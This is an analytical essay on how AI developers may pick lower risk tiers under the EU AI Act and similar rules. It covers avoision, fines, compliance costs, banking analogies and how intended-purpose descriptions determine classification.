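# Strategic self-classification of AI systems under risk-tiered rules

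## Risk tiers and who assigns them

Rules on artificial intelligence often impose heavier duties on riskier systems, and many let the developer decide, at least at first, how risky its own system is. For example, the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, classifies software that reads job applications as high-risk if its developer offers it for filtering applications or evaluating candidates. The developer must then run a risk management process, write technical documentation and design for human oversight. The software may avoid those duties if the developer offers it for filing applications and booking interviews. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines exclude administrative recruitment tools from the high-risk tier as long as they do not limit access to jobs or cause discrimination.

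The code can be nearly the same in both cases, but the intended purpose differs. The Act defines this purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. An employer that buys the software and uses it is a deployer.

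### Why rules use tiers

A risk tier determines how demanding the duties on an AI system or model are. If every AI system faced the same rules, a spelling checker would need the same paperwork as a credit scorer. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) read the Act as the result of two balancing decisions. Lawmakers first weigh the harm a system may do to health, safety and fundamental rights against the purpose it serves. They then weigh the risk a rule would remove against its cost to providers, deployers and regulators. They ban systems whose harm is excessive, impose requirements where these can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and leave systems unregulated where regulation would cost more than it gains.

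The Act is therefore designed to classify systems partly by purpose. For example, it bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and systems that fall under this exception are high-risk instead of prohibited. Applying such a rule requires some attention to what developers write about their products.

Duties grow with the tier, so providers and deployers have a motive to seek a lower one, as Gasiola and colleagues point out. Scope-shaping means describing or building a system so that it falls in a lower tier, or outside the rules, without a matching fall in risk. A vendor that removes the ranking function from its recruitment software and sells only the interview scheduler is not scope-shaping, because the risk has fallen along with the tier.

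### Tiers by use, by compute and by capability

The recruitment example falls under rules that classify systems by use. Under self-classification, a provider compares its system with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and decides without prior approval whether it is high-risk. Even if the use is listed, Article 6(3) lets a provider declare its system not high-risk if it thinks the use poses no significant risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* requires the provider to document that assessment before the system reaches the market, register the system, and give the documentation to national authorities on request.

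Other rules classify models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written in FLOP. These rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and do not depend on how anyone describes a model's use. The legal test in the European Commission's *Article 51* is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, and is a systemic-risk model, until the provider shows otherwise. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations.

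An EU provider of a model that may pose systemic risk has less freedom than a seller of recruitment software. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test for systemic risk or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified. For a listed use, by contrast, the provider's declaration stands until an authority finds sufficient reason to look into it.

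The remaining family is company policies, usually called safety frameworks, that classify models by measured capability. A company commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability such as giving real help to someone building a weapon. The company writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds some internal structure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must define and allocate in its framework: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This can partly separate the people who own a risk from the people who check it, though all still answer to the same company.

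| Basis of the tier | What triggers the upper tier | Who decides first | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use: high-risk systems in the EU | A use listed in Annex III, or a safety role in certain regulated products | The provider | A national market surveillance authority |
| Compute: systemic-risk models in the EU | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The provider, who must notify the Commission | The Commission |
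| Compute: California and New York | More than 10^26 FLOP; the heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue | The developer | The state attorney general, by suing for penalties |
| Capability: company frameworks | Test results that reach a threshold the company has set | The company | Nobody outside it under the framework itself; in the EU, the Commission can demand risk mitigation |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information about the most advanced models, test them, require mitigation measures, order a model's withdrawal and fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission describes these powers as a fallback for when "technical compliance dialogues" with the provider are not enough, so for now it will usually discuss a company's reading of its own tests with the company before using these powers.

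### The structure of the AI Act, and when it applies

The Act sorts AI systems, as opposed to models, into four layers. The top layer covers practices that Article 5 prohibits, including certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The next layer is high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a medical device that already requires third-party assessment under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. It can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

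The Act also imposes transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Diagrams of the Act usually show these as a separate tier. Gasiola and colleagues leave them out of their list of risk levels because legal scholars dispute whether they form one. The doubt is reasonable, since a high-risk chatbot can also have transparency duties. All other systems have almost no obligations.

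General-purpose models have a separate set of rules. All their providers have basic duties, such as having a policy for complying with copyright law, and providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce those risks. Both sets of rules can apply to one product. For example, a company that builds a recruitment system on its own model may have duties for the model and further duties for the system.

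The tracks also run on different calendars. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

- 2 February 2025: the original prohibitions
- 2 August 2025: duties for general-purpose models
- 2 August 2026: transparency duties, and enforcement of the rules already applying
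- 2 December 2026: new prohibitions on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material
- 2 December 2027: high-risk rules for Annex III uses
- 2 August 2028: high-risk rules for AI in Annex I products

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Providers that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing last updated that month.

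The postponement covers both the classification rule in Article 6 and the duties that follow from it. Until December 2027, no provider can break the law by putting an Annex III system in the wrong tier, so there are no violations to count. Anything known about high-risk misclassification before that date comes from exercises with hypothetical systems, draft classifications, or comparison with other laws. By contrast, the duties on providers of systemic-risk models already apply.

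### Four routes to a low classification

Suppose that in 2028 an authority finds a CV-screening tool on the market that its provider has declared not high-risk. The declaration could have come about in four ways, and the register entry might look the same in each.

The provider may have misclassified the system through honest error. A small vendor might believe that its tool escapes the high-risk tier because a recruiter always makes the final choice. That is a mistake under the draft guidelines. Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a human makes the decision.

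The provider may instead have taken a defensible reading of an unclear text. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act's definition of risk is also open to interpretation. It combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and Gasiola and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on which event's probability the provider chooses to estimate. If a tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000 and handles 100,000 applications a year, the probability of a wrongful rejection is 0.01% for any given application, but the probability of at least one during the year is above 99.9%, assuming the errors are independent. Both figures are correct, and a provider that wants a low tier will prefer to quote the first.

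The most direct way to combine probability and severity removes that freedom. Expected risk is the sum, over all possible harms E, of P(E) × s(E), where P is the probability of the harm and s its severity. If every wrongful rejection counts equally, the tool produces an average of ten a year however the provider frames the event. But the Act does not prescribe this formula, and Gasiola and colleagues think it a poor fit because it can rate a catastrophic but very unlikely harm as minor. They call choosing whichever interpretation gives the lower figure "risk hacking". In one of their examples, a provider deliberately collects little data, observes no harm, and estimates the probability of harm at zero. That estimate is hard to defend, even if each step has textbook support.

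The third route is avoision, a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion" that means complying with the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. For example, the CV-screening provider might change its product to fit the wording of an exception while applicants remain just as likely to be unfairly rejected.

The last is unlawful misclassification, in which the provider puts the system in a tier the law does not allow, to escape the duties. For example, a provider might register its tool as a filing aid while selling it to employers as a way to rank candidates.

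The Act treats some of these cases differently. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, if a market surveillance authority finds that a system declared not to be high-risk is in fact high-risk, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance, and the provider faces a fine if it fails to do so in time. An honest mistake or a defensible reading that the authority rejects therefore leads first to correction. If the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements, the provider faces a fine for the misclassification itself. The authority would have to prove that motive from evidence such as internal messages or differences between how the provider registered the system and how it marketed it.

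This procedure does not apply to avoision, because if the provider has met the letter of the rule, there is nothing to reclassify. How often that will happen depends on the courts, which in the EU consider a provision's purpose as well as its wording. A judge who considers the purpose of an exception may conclude that the provider never met it, in which case what looked like avoision was a misclassification.

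### A taxonomy of avoision

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) give the most systematic account of how avoision under the Act could work. They look for weak points in the text of the law, as security testers do when they attack a computer system, and sort the strategies by how much of the law a firm escapes.

At the level of scope, a firm avoids the Act altogether. It may wrap an AI model in human review or conventional software and argue that the result is not an "AI system", or keep the model and its direct outputs outside the EU while still serving EU users. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers likewise used radiation and chemicals to induce mutations, which gave them similar crops that the rules did not cover.

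At the level of exemptions, the firm accepts that the Act covers its kind of AI but claims an exception, chiefly the one for scientific research or the one for open-source release. Japan's whaling fleet similarly used a research exemption to kill about 330 whales a year.

At the level of categories, the firm stays within the Act's scope but aims for a category with lighter duties. Chrysler did something similar when it designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck, a class with easier environmental requirements in the United States. The Act has three sets of categories that a firm can target, including the level of risk and the operator's role. To get a lower risk level, a developer might choose benchmarks that understate a model's abilities or keep its training compute below the threshold. Among operators, providers have the heaviest duties, so a provider has a reason to specify a narrow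 intended purpose and let any customer who goes beyond it become the provider instead. A customer who wants to avoid that role may adapt a system with written prompts rather than further training, in order to argue that it has made no "substantial modification". Yew and colleagues cite an earlier example of shifting responsibility this way under EU data protection law, in which Microsoft argued that a school was responsible for telling students about their data.

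The last set is the type of AI, with education as the case study. A system for assessing students is high-risk. A company could instead release a general-purpose model, mention education as one of its many uses, and reach the same classrooms with fewer duties. This argument was more persuasive in 2025 than it is now. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Commission's later draft guidelines in effect presume that a broadly marketed multi-purpose system has high-risk purposes unless the provider has clearly excluded them in all its documentation. If the final guidelines keep that presumption and courts accept it, the strategy will work much less well for companies that sell finished systems.

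The taxonomy includes only behaviours that comply with the letter of the Act, run contrary to its intent in some way, and are economically rational, for instance because they cost less than compliance. These criteria do not depend on the firm's motives, so a laboratory that keeps its findings to itself for ordinary commercial reasons, and benefits from the research exemption while doing so, could qualify without having planned to avoid the rules. Whether a practice runs contrary to the Act's intent is also open to argument, since the Act aims both to protect people and to promote innovation, and a practice can serve one aim at the expense of the other.

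Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the Act was new, firms were still working out their response, and there was "little documentation of avoision in the wild", so they rely heavily on examples involving seeds, whales and cars. They add that court rulings may make some of the strategies implausible. The taxonomy is a good guide to where scope-shaping could occur, but it gives no estimate of how common it is.

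## What a developer gains and risks by choosing a lower tier

A developer that cares only about money will choose the lower tier when it expects to save more than it expects to lose. In symbols, the lower tier pays when

S > p × q × L

S is the developer's saving in compliance costs plus the value of releasing the product earlier. The chance that an authority reviews the classification is p, and the chance that the reviewer then overturns it is q. L is the fine plus the developer's other losses if the classification is overturned, such as redesign costs, damages and departing customers.

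Suppose, for illustration, that the lower tier saves a company €300,000 and that an overturned classification would cost it €15 million. If the chance of review is 2% and the chance that a review overturns the classification is 50%, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × €15 million, or €150,000. That is half the saving, so the company can expect to gain by misclassifying. To deter it, the combined chance of being reviewed and overturned would have to exceed 2%, the ratio of the saving to the loss. If half of reviews still overturned the classification, authorities would have to review more than one in 25 such systems.

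Honest error, defensible interpretation, avoision and unlawful misclassification differ mostly in q. A provider that registers a system as a filing aid but advertises it as a ranking tool has a high q if anyone looks. A defensible reading lowers q, and successful avoision brings it close to zero. p depends on the authorities' staff and priorities, and it may be very small. New York City, for example, did very little to enforce its law on hiring software in the law's first two years.

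The time period matters too, because a misclassified product usually stays on the market for years. If the chance of review is 2% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one review in five years is 9.6%. The expected loss in the example then rises to about €720,000, well above the original saving. Some compliance costs also recur every year, so S and p have to cover the same period.

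For many providers, though, €15 million overstates the loss L. A provider that acted in good faith and fixes its system on time may pay no fine under Article 80. If its only loss is €400,000 in redesign costs, the expected loss at the original p × q of 1% is €4,000. The deterrent therefore depends heavily on whether authorities can prove motive.

### Who faces which fine

The amended Article 99, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, caps fines for breaching the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's top fine of €35 million or 7% applies only to prohibited practices, though Yew and colleagues cite it as a reason for firms to keep to the letter of the law.

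The percentage matters more than the fixed sum for large companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a fine of up to €300 million. If misclassifying saves it €300,000, a p × q just over 0.1% is enough to deter it.

For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the maximum fine is the lower of the two limits. A firm with a turnover of €5 million risks at most 3% of that, or €150,000. If the lower tier saves it €300,000, the fine alone would not deter it, even if an authority were certain to review the system and overturn the classification. The same is true of any SME that would save €300,000 and has a turnover below €10 million.

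The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended the lower cap on fines to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown SME status but are not yet large. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine fell from €15 million to €3 million. Legislators wanted to keep growing companies from suddenly facing the rules for large enterprises. The new cap does not cover prohibited practices, for which a small mid-cap still faces a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher.

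When authorities set a fine, they should consider, where appropriate, any financial benefit the company gained, whether it acted intentionally, and whether it reported the breach itself. They can raise a large company's fine enough to cancel out its saving, but they cannot exceed the cap for a small company. Misleading an authority that asks for information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which is €50,000 for the firm with €5 million in turnover. Even if that firm paid both fines in full, a total of €200,000, it would still come out €300,000 ahead.

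Providers of general-purpose models face different penalty rules. Article 101 lets the Commission fine them up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations, with no lower cap for small firms. A model developer with a turnover of €5 million could in theory face a €15 million fine, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

### What compliance costs

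The saving is harder to estimate than the fine. Two figures recur in the debate: that the Act adds 17% to the cost of an AI system, and that compliance can cost a company €400,000. Yew and colleagues repeat both when they explain why avoision might attract firms. Both figures go back to the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The researchers did the work in late 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act, and priced requirements from an earlier policy paper.

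The researchers based the 17% figure on a hypothetical average AI system worth €170,000. They estimated what it would cost to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. They counted about 343 hours of work at €32 an hour, then added purchased data, security testing and a fifth of a full-time post. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17.2% of the system's value. After they subtracted work that companies would do anyway, the projected cost for 2025 fell to €18,629, or 11%. These figures may be too low, because most experts at a workshop the researchers held thought €32 an hour did not reflect what AI specialists earn.

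The €400,000 figure mainly measures the cost of proving compliance. It rests largely on the experience of Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips. He described what a company with 100 employees would spend to bring one medical device to market, and the researchers applied his numbers to AI. The company would need a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products), an information-security system, audits of both, and technical documentation. One-off costs came to between €193,000 and €330,050, and upkeep to €71,400 a year, mostly one employee's salary. The first-year total was therefore €264,400 to €401,450. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop thought these estimates were the most realistic.

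| Estimate | What it covers | Company assumed |
|---|---|---|
| €29,277 a year | Meeting five requirements for one system | Does none of the work already |
| €18,629 a year | The same | Does part of the work already |
| €264,400–401,450 in year one | Quality and security systems, audits, and documents for one product | 100 staff, no quality management system |
| €216,000–319,000 in year one | The same | 50 staff, no quality management system |
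| €159,000–202,000 in year one | The same, but upgrading an existing quality management system | 50 staff, quality management system in place |

Even the figure in the last row may be too high. It includes the salary of someone to maintain the quality management system, although the researchers wrote that a company with an existing system would already be paying for this.

A less careful version of these figures became famous. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Mueller wrote that a typical small or mid-sized company deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. But the duty to have a quality management system falls on providers, and most companies that deploy AI are not providers. CEPS, the think tank that led the Commission's study, also objected to the €31 billion estimate in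 *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It suspected that Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI investment, even though the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk and that most companies already did some of the work.

The dispute over the €400,000 was about how many companies would have to build a quality management system from scratch. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller said that his figure included the cost of such a system, and Commission staff called it "misleading" to count that cost because most companies making AI systems already had one. That may be true of a medical device maker, but it is less plausible for a young software company that has never sold a regulated product. For such a company with around 100 staff, €400,000 is a reasonable upper estimate.

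It is still too high for CV-screening software, because the Act lets providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most Annex III uses, including recruitment. Without outside audits and reviews, Cobbaert's figures come to roughly €187,000 to €287,000 for the same company. AI in Annex I products generally does need an outside assessment, and some published cost figures for it are much higher. The Parliament Magazine's opinion article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 workers, plus up to €150,000 a year.

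Whether the fine can deter the €5 million firm depends on how much the firm would save by misclassifying. If it has no quality management system, the €300,000 saving in the example is realistic and the fine cannot deter it. If it already has one and would save only €29,277, the fine could deter it, but only if p × q exceeded about 20%, which is still a lot of enforcement to expect from a new authority.

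None of these estimates includes the value of earlier release. The Commission's researchers called delayed market entry a major cost but did not quantify it. An early release can also save money regardless of classification, because under the amended Article 111 the high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. A vendor that launches its CV-screening tool for private employers in November 2027 could therefore lawfully avoid the duties as long as it does not significantly change the design.

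### Reasons to choose the higher tier

Fines alone give many small providers little reason to classify their systems as high-risk, but liability to injured people gives them another. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant shows that a product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, the court presumes the product was defective. A provider that wrongly skipped the high-risk duties would then start from a weak position. This matters most for systems that can injure people or damage property. The directive does not cover the loss of a job opportunity, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on other law, such as anti-discrimination rules.

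Customers can encourage or discourage a low classification. An employer that uses a high-risk system has its own duties and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for neglecting them. A cautious employer will therefore want to see the vendor's reasoning before relying on a low classification. But a correct low classification frees the employer, as well as the vendor, from high-risk duties, so some buyers may prefer a vendor who says the tool is not high-risk.

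Damage to a company's reputation is hard to estimate, and it occurs only if other people learn of the breach. The Commission's AI Office directly supervises some systems, including many that companies build on their own general-purpose models. When it finds a breach, it must publish a decision that names the company and states any penalty. It can also charge the company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply. It can impose fines for up to five years after a continuing breach ends, so withdrawing a product does not immediately remove the risk.

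Late reclassification can also be expensive. A provider that has not kept records of its training data may be unable to reconstruct them, and human oversight is easier to design in at the start than to add later. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of German AI start-ups, advises companies to classify products early to avoid "costly surprises" and redesigns. It also found that start-up funding did not yet differ by risk tier. This finding is only descriptive, but it suggests that investors were not yet giving high-risk companies less funding because of their compliance costs, or more because they were ready to comply.

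Some companies will avoid the choice by not building regulated systems at all, which a few of the stakeholders interviewed for the Commission's study said they might do. This also lowers the number of systems in the high-risk tier, but without developers shaping a system's scope to fit a lower one.

### Why sharp steps produce clusters

Compliance costs jump at a tier boundary. Suppose a ranking feature would earn a recruitment product an extra €200,000 but move it into the high-risk tier, adding €300,000 in compliance costs. The vendor does better without the feature. If the feature earned €400,000, the vendor would keep it and comply. Products therefore cluster just below the boundary when the feature that would push them over it is worth less than the added compliance costs. Some vendors will remove the feature, while others will find it cheaper to keep it and describe it differently.

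French labour law has a step of this kind because many obligations begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garincano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. By comparing this pattern with the one their economic model predicts without the rules, they estimated that the obligations cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total welfare loss at 3.4% of GDP if wages adjust only partly, and 1.3% if wages can fall freely.

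The clearest parallel in AI is a compute threshold, because a developer can count operations much as an employer counts staff. The high-risk tier has no such scale. A system just below its boundary differs slightly from a high-risk one in function or description, and a regulator cannot plot those differences on a graph and look for a cluster. In both fields, a regulator also cannot tell from a cluster alone what caused it. A firm that reports 49 employees may have stopped hiring or may have miscounted, and only inspecting the firm will show which.

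Graduated duties would weaken the incentive to sit just below a threshold. Suppose five steps of €60,000, each for a slightly riskier class of product, replaced the single €300,000 step. A provider that understated its product's risk by one class would then save €60,000, so with a potential loss of €15 million, a p × q of just over 0.4% would be enough to deter it, instead of 2%. Vendors would also drop fewer useful features to stay below a threshold. However, there would be four more boundaries to argue over. A provider willing to claim the lowest class for its riskiest product would also still save the full €300,000, so graduation helps only if reviewers find large misstatements easier to spot than small ones.

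### What banks did with their own risk estimates

Banking has long had graduated duties. Under the international Basel rules, when banks use their own models to estimate a loan's risk, the capital they must hold against it rises with the estimate instead of jumping at a single threshold. If graduated duties were enough to produce honest estimates, these banks' estimates should have been accurate.

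Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied Germany's decision to let banks use their own models to rate loan risk for regulatory purposes. Banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules. The banks systematically underreported risk, and those with more to gain underreported it more. In the 2016 version of the paper, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had rated as safer for regulatory purposes, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. A bank making an honest error would have believed its own estimate and had no reason to charge more.

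A second study, *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), examined banks' trading losses. Banks report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only 1% of days, and hold capital in proportion to it. Begley and colleagues counted how often actual losses exceeded the reported level. When a bank's own capital fell, making new capital more valuable to it, its losses exceeded that level more often in the following quarter. Under the Basel rules, a bank can have up to four such breaches in a year without penalty. The fifth raises its capital requirement, and further breaches raise it again, up to a limit. The benefit of underreporting therefore changes abruptly at these thresholds, and Begley and colleagues used one of them to show that the incentive caused the underreporting.

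A graduated scale removes the cluster but still leaves a reason to understate every estimate slightly. I expect the same in AI wherever a developer measures its own risk and its obligations depend on the result, and AI developers have more opportunity to understate.

Supervisors must approve a bank's model before the bank may use it, whereas a provider can rely on Article 6(3) without approval. Enough loans also default within a few years for researchers to check the bank's estimates against outcomes. Nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so a provider could understate the risk of its CV-screening tool for years without any figures proving it wrong.

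The AI Act also differs from the banking rules in who benefits. Behn and colleagues found that large banks gained from the model-based rules at the expense of smaller ones. Large AI companies can likewise afford more lawyers and tests, but they face much larger fines. Under the Act, small firms have the least to fear from a fine, and those without a quality management system could also save a lot by choosing a lower tier.

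## Describing the intended purpose

The provider writes the documents that establish a product's intended purpose, so the cheapest way to move the product into a lower risk tier is often to describe it differently.

The most detailed guidance on how to judge that purpose is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than planned, and the Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December, so the details below could still change.

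### From purpose to tier

A provider first checks whether its product meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers software that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. It then works out what the product is for and compares that purpose with Annex III. The areas in the annex are much broader than the uses listed under them, and only a listed use counts. For example, the European Commission includes a tool that targets advertisements for a specific vacancy in the employment uses, but not one that advertises the company as a pleasant place to work.

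A system is high-risk under Article 6(2) only if its intended purpose includes a listed use. Such a system is high-risk unless the provider can rely on the Article 6(3) filter, which exempts certain minor tasks. The provider has to classify the system before it reaches the market, so it can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

Article 3(12) bases intended purpose on the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials, statements, and technical documentation. The list does not include how customers use the product. A vendor that knows from its logs that many customers use its software to rank job applicants can argue that they are misusing it, because the Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose.

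An authority may also have less evidence than the list suggests. The Act requires technical documentation and instructions for use only for high-risk systems, so a provider that has always considered its product outside Annex III may never have written them. It also does not have to register the product or document its assessment, because those duties apply to providers that rely on the filter. An authority checking the purpose might have only the provider's website, sales presentations and terms of use.

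The intended purpose includes the context of use, so the tier can depend on who the customer is. Under the draft, software is high-risk if it helps an employment agency match candidates to vacancies, but not if it ranks vacancies for a jobseeker and shows the results only to that jobseeker. Both products may compare the same CVs with the same job descriptions. The difference in tier is easy to defend here because a bad match shown only to the jobseeker does not stop an employer from seeing the application.

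Customer type is a less reliable guide in credit scoring. Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, but not those that assess only companies. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons when they do business. Yet in one of its examples, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. A supplier of credit software could cite whichever passage supports the classification it prefers.

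Several of the Act's Annex III uses that concern public authorities also cover private bodies acting on their behalf, so a provider cannot lower the tier of a tool for deciding benefit claims by selling it only to the private contractors that handle the claims. But an accounting firm that is legally required to look for money laundering acts on its own behalf, so its software does not count as a law enforcement system.

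### One program sold four ways

The table shows how the draft guidelines would treat four ways of selling the same program, which reads a batch of documents, compares each one with criteria that the user types in, and returns a ranked list.

| Product | Terms of use | Advertising | Tier under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant-ranking tool | Allow hiring | Shows a recruiter ranking CVs | High-risk |
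| Document assistant | Forbid hiring | Shows a manager ranking CVs | High-risk |
| Document assistant | Do not mention hiring | Promises help with any document | High-risk |
| Assistant for invoices and supplier contracts | Forbid all Annex III uses | Shows only invoices and contracts | Not high-risk |

The applicant-ranking tool is a simple case. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include almost identical software, which sorts candidates into a "top 5" or labels them "high fit" and "low fit".

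In the second case, the advertising contradicts the terms of use, and the advertising prevails. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier just by stating that it excludes high-risk uses if its examples or product positioning promote them. It has to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all its materials. The Commission counts contracts, terms of service and usage policies as such materials, although Article 3(12) does not name them. A provider can therefore use its terms as evidence of a narrow purpose, but an authority will read them alongside its other materials.

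The provider of this second product may have reached its low classification through an honest error, if its lawyers wrote the terms and its marketing team made the advertisement without reading them. The company could correct that error by withdrawing either the advertisement or the low classification. But if it added the ban on hiring so that it could keep advertising to recruiters without the high-risk duties, it has misclassified the product unlawfully.

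The presumption about broadly marketed systems applies to the third provider, even though it has not contradicted itself. Because the provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its system's purpose will be "deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". The Commission adds that this applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do; ranking CVs is an obvious use for software that ranks documents.

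The fourth product avoids the high-risk tier even though its code could rank CVs just as well. Under the draft, a system is not high-risk merely because of what it can do. In a footnote on procurement software, for example, the Commission accepts that a tool for comparing tenders does not become a recruitment system merely because it could evaluate a bid from a self-employed person. However, the tool must not in practice select or reject the person instead of the proposal.

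Whether the fourth provider is scope-shaping depends on its customers. If they use the program for invoices, the risk to job applicants has fallen along with the tier. If many rank CVs anyway and the provider knows it, this is avoision, because the provider has met the draft's wording while applicants remain exposed. The draft does not require the provider to block CVs or watch for them. A technical block would make the exclusion much more convincing, but the provider would lose sales to customers who ignore the terms.

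### Uses the provider never mentioned

The third product, the assistant whose vendor promises help with any document, is the most open to legal dispute. The intended purpose is what the provider specifies, so a vendor that has never mentioned hiring can argue that hiring is not part of it. One answer is that a promise to help with any document does specify a use, one broad enough to include CVs.

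The vendor could also point to Article 25, which covers customers who turn a general-purpose system that is not high-risk into a high-risk one. This implies that some general-purpose systems start outside the high-risk tier. The draft allows for this, because a general-purpose system stays outside the tier if its provider properly excludes high-risk uses. The Commission's reading is therefore plausible, although the Court of Justice could still decide that silence is not enough to establish a purpose.

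The draft does not say how consistent an exclusion has to be, or how many lapses would defeat it. A company whose website carefully excludes high-risk uses may still have a salesperson who demonstrates the product on CVs, or may publish a testimonial from a recruitment agency. DLA Piper notes that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise it for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which touch on Annex III areas. These companies would have to drop some of that advertising or accept the high-risk duties, and adding a clause to their terms of service may not be enough.

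AI agents choose their own steps towards a goal, which makes it harder to list their uses in advance. A manager might ask an office agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent might rank the applicants before arranging interviews. A provider that sells its agent for general office work would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee this. To claim the lower tier, the provider has to exclude such tasks by name, and the exclusion will mean little if the agent still performs them whenever a user asks.

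The guidelines are not binding, but they will affect what a provider can safely claim. Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so that a provider who departs from it will need to document its reasons. A small company may find it cheaper to follow a reading it disagrees with than to be the first to contest it in court.

### Why the provider decides first

The Act lets a company write the description that determines its AI system's tier, even though the company benefits from a low tier. The main defence is that lawmakers wanted to limit the Act's burden. According to the European Commission, the list of uses in Annex III keeps the high-risk rules targeted and spares most AI systems in the eight areas from unnecessary regulation. If providers needed approval before release, authorities would have to examine the purpose of many harmless products to find the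 few that belong in the higher tier. A provider also knows its own product best, and can ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk or a national authority if it is unsure.

This is a good argument for letting the provider make the first decision, but a weaker one for leaving that decision unchecked. The Commission does not defend leaving it unchecked, since market surveillance authorities supervise the assessment. But those authorities will have trouble finding products that providers consider outside Annex III, because those products do not appear in the register.

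The emphasis on advertising helps with this problem. A vendor that wants recruiters to buy its software has to tell them that the software can rank applicants. If it says this publicly, a competitor, a journalist or a rejected applicant can see the claim and report it. A vendor that sells through private demonstrations is much harder to catch.

### When danger counts as well as purpose

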